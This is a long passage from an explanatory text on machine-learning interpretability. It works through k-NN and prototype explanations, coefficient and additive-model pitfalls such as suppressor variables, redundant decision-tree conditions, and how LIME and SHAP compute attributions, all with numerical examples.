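In many current systems, a neural network first turns each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and a k-NN classifier then compares these embeddings instead of the raw features. The network has learned to give similar embeddings to inputs it treats as similar. People can still read the vote, which consists of k labelled records, but the distance now depends on the whole network.

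Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) built a system of this kind in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*. They started from TabICL, a network pretrained to make predictions for tables it has not seen before. TabICL computes an embedding of 512 numbers for each row and normally passes it to further layers that people cannot interpret. They replaced those layers with a weighted vote among the training records, with k-NN as one option. Across 55 datasets, the system performed about as well as existing models of the same type.

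Miftachov and colleagues rate interpretability on a scale from 0, for an opaque function, to 3, for a vote in which a record's weight depends only on its distance. Ordinary k-NN scores 3 whether it uses raw features or their embeddings, and the two versions differ only on a separate scale for how much a model adapts to its dataset. The shared score describes the vote accurately, but a loan officer would notice a large difference. The officer can say that income accounts for 4 of the 5 units of distance between C and the applicant when the model uses raw features, but with embeddings could say only that the unnamed 212th number accounts for some share. Miftachov and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their design as one that concentrates the complexity in the embedding.

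The votes may not even show a label's full effect. When the lender corrected a clerical error in C's label, one vote changed and all the distances stayed the same. But the network in this system takes the training labels as part of its input when it computes embeddings, so correcting one label could also change the distances and therefore which records vote.

*Prototype networks* have a related problem. They compare parts of an image with learned examples, called prototypes, and add up the similarities with different weights for each class. An explanation that shows only the strongest match can therefore be the same for two images with different predictions. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example with five prototypes and two kinds of penguin. In the first image, the strongest match is a royal penguin's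 beak, with a similarity of 8, and the network scores "royal" at 115 and "emperor" at 47. In the second image, the royal beak is again the strongest match at 8, but two emperor features match better than before, so "emperor" wins with a score of 137.

Soria and colleagues then adapted sufficient reasons to such networks. They fix how similar the image is to certain prototypes, rather than fixing pixels, and check that the prediction can't change. They trained networks on seven image collections and counted how many of the strongest matches they had to fix to guarantee a prediction. The average was about 9 for MNIST, 25 for cars, 239 for birds, and 897 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred categories. They conclude that the usual display of ten prototypes is misleading for nearly all predictions outside MNIST. That may be a little harsh, because their check allows for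 every combination of similarities within certain limits. Some of those combinations may not correspond to any possible image, so the true numbers could be lower. But the penguin example shows that a short list can leave out what decided the prediction. The later paper *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to other designs of prototype network.

An advantage of a k-NN classifier on embeddings is that only k examples vote, so users can see them all. But a list of voters or prototypes doesn't explain why the network placed two images close together.

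### Neighbours that did not vote

People also use neighbours to explain models other than k-NN. They train an ordinary neural network, find the training images closest to a test image, and present these as the reason for the prediction. This may look just like a k-NN explanation, but the network doesn't predict by taking a vote among those images. Their similarity to the test image doesn't show whether they influenced the network.

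Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) examined this in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* with two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For 1,000 test images from each dataset, they found the nearest training image at each of several layers and compared its label with the network's prediction. Agreement rose from the early layers to the last, where it reached 99.8 per cent for MNIST and 88.1 per cent for CIFAR-10. Even at the last layer, the neighbour meant to explain the prediction had a different label for about one CIFAR-10 photograph in eight.

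Next, for 500 test images from each collection, they removed between 1 and 20 of the image's neighbours from the training data, retrained the network from scratch, and checked whether the prediction changed. On MNIST it changed for at most 1 per cent of the images. On CIFAR-10 it changed for between 19 and 23 per cent, but removing more neighbours made no clear difference. Removing one changed 21.2 per cent of predictions, and removing twenty changed 19.5 per cent.

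Retraining alone can change a network's predictions, because training involves chance, so the CIFAR-10 figures may not show that the neighbours mattered. The network's error fell for about 70 per cent of the photographs after their neighbours were removed, which suggests that something other than the removal affected it. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no comparison, such as retraining after removing random images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an MNIST benchmark that includes one. Removing random examples hardly changed the error, while removing examples that a separate method had identified as helpful increased it.

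For a real k-NN classifier, the same test takes seconds and needs no retraining. If the lender deletes A or C from the file, the original applicant is refused, but deleting B doesn't change the approval. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) brings this advantage to neural networks by having a classic model such as k-NN make the predictions from the network's embeddings. The neighbours then do decide the outcome, and anyone contesting a decision can ask which training records would have to be removed to change it. However, the distances still depend on the network's embeddings, and outsiders can't see the neighbours if the training data are private.

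### Exact calculations after training

Sufficient reasons, counterfactuals and the comparison of C with D are post-hoc explanations because separate procedures produce them after training. When a program computes them exactly from a classifier's own records and distance measure, they are also true of that classifier. For example, the program can calculate whether the loan applicant would still get approval with savings 600 euros lower.

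The method of Bley and colleagues shows where approximation begins. They first rewrite a k-NN classifier as a small neural network that makes exactly the same predictions. Its first layer has one unit for each pair of records with opposite labels, and the unit computes how much closer the case is to one record than to the other in squared distance. Two further layers select the pair that decides the vote. For the original loan applicant, the network selects C and D and reproduces, without any approximation so far, the earlier total of 4, with −4 for income and +8 for savings.

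Their next step is to divide the result among the features, which involves choices. With their recommended settings, this step spreads the result over several pairs of records and measures each feature from a reference point only part of the way towards the boundary. For C and D alone, that reference point gives −3.2 for income and +6.4 for savings. These add up to 3.2 instead of 4, so a fifth of the result is missing.

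The less exact version did better in the feature-removal tests. This is possible because an exact split shows how two distances differ, which need not give the best order for removing features. An approximation can therefore be useful, but somebody has to check it against its intended purpose.

An explanation produced after training can still be faithful. The total for the refused applicant was wrong because it used an average over several records instead of the comparison that decided the vote. The correct total was also calculated after training, and it took no more work.

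## Reading linear models, additive models and decision trees

A person needs the training records to read a k-NN prediction. Linear models, additive models and decision trees don't need the records after training, because they compute each prediction from a short sum or a series of questions. A person with the formula can often recompute a prediction in a minute or two. People tend to make mistakes later, when they interpret the numbers.

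### Coefficients and contributions

A *linear regression* multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its *coefficient*, and adds the results to a constant, the *intercept*. The taxi tariff has this form, with an intercept of 3 euros and a coefficient of 2 euros per kilometre. A feature's *contribution* is its coefficient times the difference between its value and some baseline. With a baseline of zero kilometres, distance contributes 20 euros to the fare for a 10-kilometre ride. If the baseline is instead an average ride of 12 kilometres, distance contributes −4 euros, because this ride costs 23 euros and the average one costs 27. Both figures are correct, so a contribution means little without its baseline.

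The usual misreading is to treat the feature with the largest coefficient as the most important one. Coefficients depend on units. If the taxi company measured distance in metres, the coefficient would fall from 2 to 0.002, but distance would still contribute 20 euros. (In the k-NN loan example, a change of units turned an approval into a refusal. In a linear model, the lender only has to convert the coefficient, and every prediction stays the same.)

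*Logistic regression* uses the same kind of sum to predict a probability. The sum gives the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. To get back to the probability, one computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose a lender uses such a model to predict whether an applicant will repay. The intercept is −1, each year in the current job adds 0.8, and each missed payment in the past year subtracts 0.5. An applicant with two years in the job and one missed payment has log-odds of −1 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, which corresponds to a repayment probability of 0.525. Compared with zero years in the job and no missed payments, the job contributes +1.6 to the log-odds and the missed payment −0.5.

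These contributions add up in log-odds, but they don't add up in probability:

| Case | Log-odds | Probability | Change from 0.525 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0.1 | 0.525 | |
| No years in the job | −1.5 | 0.182 | −0.343 |
| No missed payment | 0.6 | 0.646 | +0.121 |
| Neither | −1.0 | 0.269 | −0.256 |

The two separate changes add up to −0.222, but setting both features to zero lowers the probability by 0.256. The totals differ because the same change in log-odds moves the probability most when it is near 0.5 and very little when it is near 0 or 1. If other features had already brought the log-odds to 4, adding another 1.6 would raise the probability only from 0.982 to 0.996.

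Dividing the 0.256 between the two features therefore requires an extra rule. Removing the job first lowers the probability by 0.343, but removing it after the missed payment lowers it by 0.377, and neither order is more correct. A lender can avoid the problem by reporting contributions in log-odds, though few applicants will know what log-odds are.

People also misread the coefficient itself by treating a change in the odds as a change in the probability. Since e^0.8 is about 2.23, each extra year in the job multiplies the odds of repayment by 2.23. For this applicant, another year would raise the probability of repayment from 0.525 to 0.711, or by about a third, so it would be wrong to say that repayment becomes "more than twice as likely". The probability is multiplied by nearly the same factor as the odds only when it is very small.

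A feature's contribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant, with three years in the job and no missed payments, the baseline log-odds are 1.4. Two years in the job then contribute −0.8 instead of +1.6, although the coefficient is positive and nothing about the applicant has changed.

### When a correct reading misleads about the world

All of this describes how the model calculates its predictions. People usually also want to learn about the borrowers or patients, and a correctly read coefficient can be poor evidence about them.

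A linear model's coefficients can be misleading when features overlap. Suppose everyone in the training data has spent exactly as long at their current address as in their current job. Coefficients of 0.8 for the job and 0 for the address then give the same predictions as 0.4 and 0.4, or as 2 and −1.2, so the data gives no basis for choosing between them. Someone who saw only the last pair might conclude that living longer at the same address makes people less likely to repay a loan.

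More varied data would solve that problem, but there is a second one that it would not solve. Suppose a depot estimates the cargo on its lorries from the loaded weight and the empty weight. Drivers take whichever lorry is free, so light and heavy lorries get the same loads:

| Empty weight (tonnes) | Loaded weight (tonnes) | Cargo (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 5 |
| 8 | 18 | 10 |
| 14 | 19 | 5 |
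| 14 | 24 | 10 |

The only linear model that makes no errors subtracts the empty weight from the loaded weight, so its coefficients are 1 for loaded weight and −1 for empty weight. The empty weight alone is useless for predicting cargo, because both kinds of lorry carry 7.5 tonnes on average. It helps only by cancelling the part of the loaded weight that isn't cargo. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. Someone could read the −1 correctly and still wrongly conclude that heavier lorries at the depot carry less.

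*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a noisier version, in which one feature contains the signal plus noise and the other, the suppressor, contains only related noise. In the best possible classifier, the suppressor's coefficient is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's, where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. With c = 0.9 and s₁ three times s₂, the suppressor's coefficient is 2.7 times as large in magnitude as the informative feature's.

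Part of that is again due to units. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation puts the two on a common scale, and in this set-up the suppressor then always ranks second but keeps a nonzero coefficient. For the lorries, the empty weight's scaled coefficient is still about three-quarters the size of the loaded weight's.

Suppressors are probably common in medicine. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model needs age as an input to detect whether a reading is high for the patient's age. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) has a similar example with a marker whose normal level differs between the sexes.

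Suppose the marker is normally 10 in men and 14 in women, and the disease adds 3. An ill man then has a reading of 13, and a healthy woman has 14. A model that includes sex as a feature can subtract the right baseline and diagnose both correctly. An auditor who sees a large coefficient for sex might suspect discrimination and have the feature removed. The model would then rate the healthy woman as more likely to be ill than the ill man. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a non-zero weight on a protected attribute does not show whether the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence.

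The formula isn't enough to answer this, because it contains no information about how the features vary together. If a driver moves the same cargo from an 8-tonne lorry to a 14-tonne one, the empty and loaded weights both rise by 6 tonnes and the predicted cargo stays the same. If a clerk mistakenly enters the empty weight as 14 instead of 8 and leaves the loaded weight alone, the predicted cargo falls by 6 tonnes. The coefficient describes only the second case, where the empty weight changes by itself.

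Wilming and colleagues describe a 2014 remedy that replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. For the lorries, this gives 6.25 for the loaded weight and 0 for the empty weight. These values are more useful than the coefficients to somebody studying the depot, but less useful to the clerk, who might conclude that a typing error in the empty weight would be harmless. Wilming and colleagues also acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be completely unrelated to the outcome, and that the right importance is unclear when they are related.

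*Scrutinizing XAI* argues that such examples refute the view that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong, since anyone can still recompute the depot's estimate and see how much each feature contributed to it. But the examples are a fair objection to treating a list of coefficients as findings about the world. Adding LIME or SHAP doesn't solve this problem. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas showing that LIME and the usual form of SHAP also give suppressors non-zero scores. Haufe and colleagues concede that a simple model with few features at least leaves fewer of them to investigate.

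### Curves in additive models

A linear model assumes that the fifth year in a job counts as much as the first. An additive model drops this assumption by giving each feature a curve. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) writes the general form as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is the intercept, and each f is the curve for one feature. The function g leaves E[y] unchanged when the model predicts an amount and converts it to log-odds when the model predicts a probability. A linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

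To read a prediction, a person finds the applicant's value on the horizontal axis of each curve, reads off the height, and adds up the heights. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which work like a small map with two axes. A lender's model might give:

| Term | Applicant's value | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | +0.2 |
| Income | 2,800 euros a month | +0.6 |
| Savings | 4,000 euros | +0.3 |
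| Income and savings together | both of the above | −0.4 |
| Total | | +0.7 |

The total corresponds to a probability of 0.668. The easiest mistake is to read the height of a curve as the effect of a change. Suppose the income curve climbs until 2,500 euros and then stays flat. Income is then the strongest point in the applicant's favour, but a pay rise would add nothing on this curve. The slope at the applicant's position shows the effect of a small change, while the height shows only how the present value compares with the baseline. The pair term complicates this, because a pay rise would also move the applicant on its map. A lender who shows the applicant only the income curve leaves out the pair term, which is two-thirds as large.

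The heights also depend on where each curve's zero is set. Adding 1 to the whole income curve and subtracting 1 from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged but makes income look much more helpful. Software usually avoids this by shifting each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, so heights are measured from the average.

Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, used the Explainable Boosting Machine, a popular modern additive model from Microsoft Research. Its training procedure cycles repeatedly through the features, each time fitting a very small decision tree on one feature to the remaining errors. The many small corrections for a feature add up to its curve. The procedure also looks for useful pairs of features and averages the curves over several models trained on different samples. The finished model is a set of lookup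 tables whose entries anyone can add up.

They trained it on census data to predict whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars a year. In the first model, sex was the fourth most important feature, with an average contribution of 0.437 in either direction. They then searched for settings that would also keep the rate of high-income predictions similar for men and women. In the resulting model, sex fell to tenth place, with an average contribution of 0.140. The quality of the predictions hardly changed, going from 0.929 to 0.928 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

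Both models are transparent, and each set of curves accurately describes its model. But the curves give very different impressions of how strongly sex is related to income, and the models' accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other. The lower figure doesn't prove that the second model treats men and women more equally, because other features that correlate with sex may now account for some of its effect on the predictions.

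Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, identify several ways in which the data can fail to determine the curves, and they urge caution in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, find that the curves can also make suppressors look important, even though these features carry no information about the outcome. They extend the covariance remedy from linear models to additive ones.

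### Needless conditions on a tree's path

A decision tree should be the easiest of the three to read, because there is nothing to add up. The reader starts at the top, answers one question at a time, and follows the matching branches down to a prediction. The answers along the way form the *path*, which people commonly present as the reason for the prediction.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a high income and high savings, or both a permanent job and a clean repayment record. An applicant has a high income, low savings, a permanent job and a clean record. A decision tree that starts with income tests all four features, in that order, before approving this applicant.

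The job and the record are enough for approval, whatever the income and savings, so two of the four conditions are unnecessary. The savings condition is also confusing, because the applicant might well think that low savings helped, although high savings would have led to approval two questions earlier. The path shows the order of the questions, and not every answer on it is a reason for the approval.

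Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) use this rule in *On Explaining Decision Trees* to argue that trees are less interpretable than people assume. Removing any question from this tree would make some of its predictions wrong, so the long path isn't the result of careless training. Adding more pairs of features joined by "or" can make the path arbitrarily long, while two conditions are still enough to guarantee the prediction.

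*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves two more general results. The first concerns rules such as "sound the alarm if any room has smoke". A tree can check only one room at a time. If only the last room it checks has smoke, the path includes a condition for every room, although smoke in that one room is enough to set off the alarm. Every tree that computes the rule correctly has such a path, whatever order it checks the rooms in.

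Izza and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a tree has no needless conditions exactly when its paths form a set of rules that never overlap and from which no condition can be deleted. They argue that such trees must be very rare in practice. The theorem doesn't show how rare, so they also measured it.

One study used two programs to train decision trees on 67 public datasets. Interpretable AI, which is designed to produce readable trees, was limited to six conditions per path. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in its trees had at least one needless condition, compared with 46.9 per cent for the other program, ITI. The results varied widely between datasets. In Interpretable AI's tree for rating cars, 86 per cent of the paths had needless conditions, while none of the 61 paths in its tree for handwritten digits did.

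They also report that these paths cover, on average, 20.1 per cent of the space of possible inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7 per cent for ITI. Every combination of values counts equally in these figures, even those that may never occur, so the paths could cover a higher or lower share of real cases.

Some programs search for the best possible small tree instead of building one question by question. Izza and colleagues examined four published trees from two such programs, and between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths had needless conditions. In one of the trees, for noughts and crosses, a path has five conditions where two would do. The sample is small, with five to nine paths per tree, but it is enough to show that making a tree as small as possible can still leave needless conditions.

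Another published tree predicts whether people will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two previous offences and no juvenile crimes, it predicts "yes". The path to that prediction includes the absence of juvenile crimes, although the tree would also predict "yes" if the person had committed some. A defendant who saw the path might reasonably wonder why a clean juvenile record would be a reason to expect another offence.

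### Removing the needless conditions

A simple procedure can remove needless conditions from the path. A program drops one condition and checks whether the remaining ones allow any path to a different prediction. It puts the condition back if they do and leaves it out otherwise, then tries the next one.

The lender's tree has four paths that end in refusal. Each one must conflict with at least one of the conditions that the program keeps:

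| Path to refusal | Conditions of the approved applicant that rule it out |
|---|---|
| Low income, no permanent job | income, job |
| Low income, permanent job, poor record | income, record |
| High income, low savings, no permanent job | job |
| High income, low savings, permanent job, poor record | record |

Income and savings can both be dropped, because the job and the record together still rule out every refusal. Dropping the job would allow the third path, and dropping the record would allow the fourth, so both must stay. Together they form a minimal sufficient reason for the approval.

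The table also shows how the applicant could have lost the loan. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) defines a *contrastive explanation* as a smallest set of features that can change the prediction while all other features stay fixed. Here the job alone is one such set, and the record alone is another.

The time needed to clean up one path grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. Izza and colleagues cleaned up a whole tree from Interpretable AI in an average of 0.06 seconds on an ordinary laptop, compared with 70 seconds to train it. For ITI's larger trees, the average was 0.29 seconds.

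Paths in deep trees can sometimes be shortened a lot. In one ITI tree for thyroid disease, a path had 40 conditions, but five or six features were enough. Some of that difference may arise because ITI often tests the same feature several times along a path, and a program could also remove this repetition by merging the conditions.

### Is shorter always better?

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. They have good reason to value brevity, because people can keep only a few things in mind. A doctor given a list of eight symptoms may overlook the two that decided the diagnosis.

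But defining interpretability by the brevity of explanations gives strange results. A neural network with millions of parameters could make a prediction that depends on a single feature. The explanation would be as short as possible, but nobody could follow how the network computed the prediction. A decision path such as "no smoke in rooms 1 to 9, smoke in room 10" would be too long to qualify, although a child could understand it.

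A short reason can also be harder to check than the full path. A person can confirm the loan applicant's path by looking at four answers, but confirming that the job and the record are enough requires going through all four paths to refusal. A large tree may have thousands of these paths, so most readers would have to trust the program that shortened the applicant's path.

It makes more sense to treat a tree's transparency as separate from how well its paths explain decisions. The tree is transparent because a person can follow the questions that lead to each prediction. The path records that process faithfully but is often a poor list of reasons. The survey table that marks added analysis as "Not needed" for trees is therefore not quite right, since an exact calculation after training can give the applicant useful information that is hard to see from the path. A lender could easily provide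 both the path and the reasons by printing the whole path and marking the conditions that were enough to decide the case.

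## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction, checked on a linear model

You can understand a linear model without LIME or SHAP, but it is useful for checking them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, states that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) ask why anyone should trust a method on a deep neural network if it can't explain a linear model.

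Suppose a café predicts its daily takings from the outdoor temperature. The model multiplies the temperature by s and adds a constant, so each extra degree adds s euros to the prediction. Temperatures in the training data are spread evenly from −10 to 10 degrees. One day the temperature is 0.1 degrees and the next day it is −0.1. The two predictions differ by 0.2s euros, and the slope is s on both days.

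### How LIME makes its bar chart

For tables of numbers, LIME first divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. The official code, which the website uithub reproduces, cuts at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The café's bins therefore run from −10 to −5, −5 to 0, 0 to 5 and 5 to 10 degrees. On the first day, the label next to the bar would be "0.00 < temperature <= 5.00". Cut-offs like those in the lung-cancer chart come from this step. With the same settings, LIME would use the same cut-offs for any other model.

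Next, the program generates 5,000 rows, the first of which is the input itself. For every other row, it picks a bin at random for each feature, with about a one in four chance for each bin. It then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. (LIME's documentation describes drawing from an ordinary bell curve, but the code does this only if the user turns the bins off.) Each feature stays in the input's bin only about a quarter of the time, although people often describe these rows as altered copies of the input.

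The program draws each feature separately, so any correlation between features disappears. For the lorry depot, it could easily generate data for a lorry that weighs 14 tonnes empty and 13 tonnes loaded. The depot's model would predict a cargo of −1 tonne, and LIME would use that prediction in its explanation like any other.

The program then replaces each value with a mark: 1 if it lies in the same bin as the input's value, and 0 if it doesn't. It also gets the model's prediction for each row and gives the row a weight, which is lower the more features have left the input's bins. Finally, it fits a linear surrogate that predicts the model's outputs from the marks alone, by choosing the coefficients β that minimise

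Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here xᵢ is the i-th row and f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for it. The row has weight πᵢ, and its mark zᵢⱼ for feature j is 1 or 0. The intercept is β₀, and βⱼ is the coefficient that LIME draws as the bar for feature j. The last term discourages large coefficients, and its strength λ is 1 by default. Garreau and von Luxburg found that this term makes practically no difference with 5,000 rows and the usual weights.

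The formula for the weights is

πᵢ = exp(−mᵢ / 2ν²)

where mᵢ is the number of features that have left the input's bins in row i, and ν is the *bandwidth*. A row that stays in all the input's bins has weight 1. A small bandwidth makes the weights fall quickly with each feature that leaves, and a large one keeps them all near 1.

By default, LIME's chart shows at most ten features. For the lung-cancer data, LIME first fits all 21 features, then keeps the ten with the largest coefficients and refits those. A missing bar therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

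For a classifier, f is the probability of one label. Logistic regression is linear in log-odds but not in probability, so the results below for linear models hold only approximately when LIME explains its probabilities. They hold exactly for a linear model that predicts an amount, like the café's.

### The default bandwidth

Published accounts give three different formulas for LIME's default bandwidth with d features. Garreau and von Luxburg give 0.75d in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) and √(0.75d) in the later *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, while Shrestha, Dubey and Liu give 0.75√d in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025). The third formula is right, because the code, as copied in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, multiplies the square root of the number of columns by 0.75.

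The differences are considerable for a dataset with 21 features:

| Formula | Bandwidth | Weight of a row that has left all 21 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75√d (the code) | 3.44 | 0.41 |
| √(0.75d) | 3.97 | 0.51 |
| 0.75d | 15.75 | 0.96 |

With the code's formula, even a row that differs from the input on every feature counts 41 per cent as much as the input itself, however many features there are, because d cancels out. Shrestha and colleagues argue that such a wide setting isn't really local, although the L in LIME stands for "local".

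Garreau and von Luxburg are satisfied with LIME's default bandwidth and advise against small ones, which push all the coefficients towards zero. A wide bandwidth is hard to avoid because of how LIME generates rows. With ten features, a row has about one chance in a million of staying in all ten of the input's bins. Among 5,000 rows, usually only the input itself does, and one row is not enough to fit ten coefficients. Shrestha and colleagues avoid this problem by generating their rows close to the input.

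### What the coefficients settle on

Because the rows are random, running LIME twice on the same prediction gives slightly different bars. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of rows grows, and they derived a formula for those values. It simplifies to

βⱼ = (average of f over rows with zⱼ = 1) − (average of f over rows with zⱼ = 0)

where both averages use the weights π. A bar in a LIME chart is therefore a comparison between two groups of rows: those where the feature stayed in the input's bin and those where it left.

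The proof requires the model's outputs to be bounded, the input to lie within the range of the training data, and λ to be 0. With ten features and four bins, the guarantee also requires more than 20 quadrillion rows, and LIME generates 5,000. The best evidence for the formula in normal use is therefore experimental. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on linear models with 10 and 20 features, using 5,000 rows each time, and the results matched the formula.

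The formula explains some of LIME's good properties. If a model doesn't use a feature, the two averages are the same and the bar is zero, apart from random noise. This holds even if the feature is strongly correlated with one the model does use, because LIME draws the features separately (which is also why it produces impossible lorries). The formula also explains why the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, and why small changes to a model's outputs have only a limited effect on the bars.

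For a linear model, the formula becomes simpler still. The other features have the same average in both groups, so they cancel out. What remains is

βⱼ = sⱼ × (mean of the input's bin − mean of the other bins)

where sⱼ is the model's coefficient for feature j and the means are those of the values LIME draws. The bandwidth has dropped out because leaving a bin reduces a row's weight by the same factor whichever other bin it moves to. The same thing happens in any additive model without pair terms.

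Garreau and von Luxburg count this as a success for LIME, because each bar is proportional to the model's true coefficient. But the factor in brackets depends on the bins and the data, differs between features, and can be negative or zero.

### Four bins or five

On the first day, the temperature is 0.1 degrees, which falls in the bin from 0 to 5. The mean of that bin is 2.5, and the means of the other bins (−7.5, −2.5 and 7.5) average −0.83, so LIME gives temperature a coefficient of 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33 times s. On the second day, the temperature is −0.1, which falls in the bin from −5 to 0, and the same calculation gives −3.33s. If s is 30 euros, the temperature bar shows 100 euros in favour of high takings on the first day and 100 euros against on the second, although the predictions differ by only 6 euros.

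Now suppose the café uses five bins, each 4 degrees wide. Both temperatures lie in the middle bin, which runs from −2 to 2 and has a mean of 0. The other four bins together also average 0, so the bar disappears on both days, whatever the slope.

| Temperature | Slope | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | s | −3.33s | 0 |
| 0.1 | s | +3.33s | 0 |
| 4.9 | s | +3.33s | +5s |
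| 9 | s | +10s | +10s |

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the disappearance with a ten-feature linear model whose training values were also spread evenly from −10 to 10. Changing from four bins to five moved all of LIME's ten coefficients close to zero. They argued that the choice of bins should not make a meaningful feature disappear.

LIME has no standard setting for five equal bins, so a user would have to program them. The code offers quartiles, deciles and bins based on a small decision tree. Deciles would give the café +1.11s and −1.11s. But a bar can also vanish with the default four bins if the data are skewed, as incomes usually are. Suppose the four quarters of a lender's customers have average monthly incomes of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 9,000 euros. The first, second and fourth quarters together also average 4,000, so a customer in the third quarter would get a bar of about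 zero for income, however large the weight on income in the lender's linear model.

The table also shows that temperatures of 0.1 and 4.9 get the same bar with four bins, although their predictions are 4.8s apart. For any model, linear or not, two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a more complicated model trained on wine data, where inputs from the same set of bins got indistinguishable explanations. LIME is therefore stable as long as an input stays within its bins, but a tiny step across a boundary can change the explanation completely.

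Because temperatures in the same bin share an explanation, the surrogate can't match every prediction. At 0.1 degrees, the café's model predicts 0.1s above the constant, while LIME's surrogate predicts 2.5s. The surrogate is linear in the marks but not in the temperature, so it can output only two values, one for temperatures inside the bin and one for the rest. With the default settings, the surrogate accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in the model's weighted outputs. LIME computes this score but doesn't display it in its standard chart, so someone who sees only the bar wouldn't know that the fit is poor.

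Turning the bins off solves the problem for the café. LIME then uses the temperature itself, divided by its standard deviation of 5.77 degrees, and gives 5.77s on both days. But the chart would lose its readable ranges, which are one of LIME's attractions. LIME's developer acknowledges this trade-off in the project's guide for contributors, which lists better alternatives to bins and better ways of generating rows as work still to do.

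### When the bandwidth changes the sign

The bandwidth had no effect on the café's bars, but it can have a large effect when features interact. Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for the wine model and found that at least one feature's coefficient changed sign, which they describe as worrying. Depending on the bandwidth, a user could conclude that the same feature raised or lowered the model's prediction for the same wine.

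A small example shows how it happens. Suppose a farm's model predicts extra yield as

fertiliser × (rainfall − 2)

Both features are measured from their average and spread evenly and independently from −10 to 10. Fertiliser helps in wet fields and harms dry ones. One field has a value of 8 for both features, so the model predicts 8 × 6 = 48. Another unit of fertiliser would add 6 to the prediction.

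Fertiliser averages 7.5 in the field's bin and −2.5 in the other bins, a difference of 10. LIME multiplies this difference by the effect of fertiliser at the average rainfall of its weighted rows, and that average depends on the bandwidth:

| Bandwidth | Average rainfall in the weighted rows | LIME's coefficient for fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | +26 |
| 1.06 (default) | 0.9 | −11 |
| Very large | 0.0 | −20 |

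With the default setting, LIME's chart would show fertiliser lowering the prediction for a field where more fertiliser would raise it. The calculation is correct. Most of the rows describe fields much drier than this one, and across those rows fertiliser does lower the yield on average. But a farmer would read the bar as describing this field, and might use less fertiliser.

A smaller bandwidth would give the right sign here, but it doesn't work in general because with many features it leaves too few rows to fit. *Explaining the Explainer*, by Garreau and von Luxburg, analyses a version of LIME that weights rows by their actual distance from the input instead of counting bins. It finds that a poor choice of bandwidth can make an important feature vanish from the explanation even when the model is linear. Two implementations of LIME may therefore respond differently to the same bandwidth.

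### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the input's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. These changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

Somebody who knows neither of the farm's features should expect an extra yield of 0. If they first learn that fertiliser is 8, they should expect 8 × (0 − 2) = −16, because rainfall is 0 on average. Learning that rainfall is 8 then raises the prediction from −16 to 48. If they learn the rainfall first, the prediction stays at 0, because fertiliser is 0 on average. Learning the fertiliser then raises the prediction by 48.

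| Order | Fertiliser | Rainfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser first | −16 | +64 | 48 |
| Rainfall first | +48 | 0 | 48 |
| Average (SHAP) | +16 | +32 | 48 |

The total is the same in every row, so the SHAP values always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, which LIME's weights are not guaranteed to do.

In general, let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in a set S are known. The SHAP value of feature j is then

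φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

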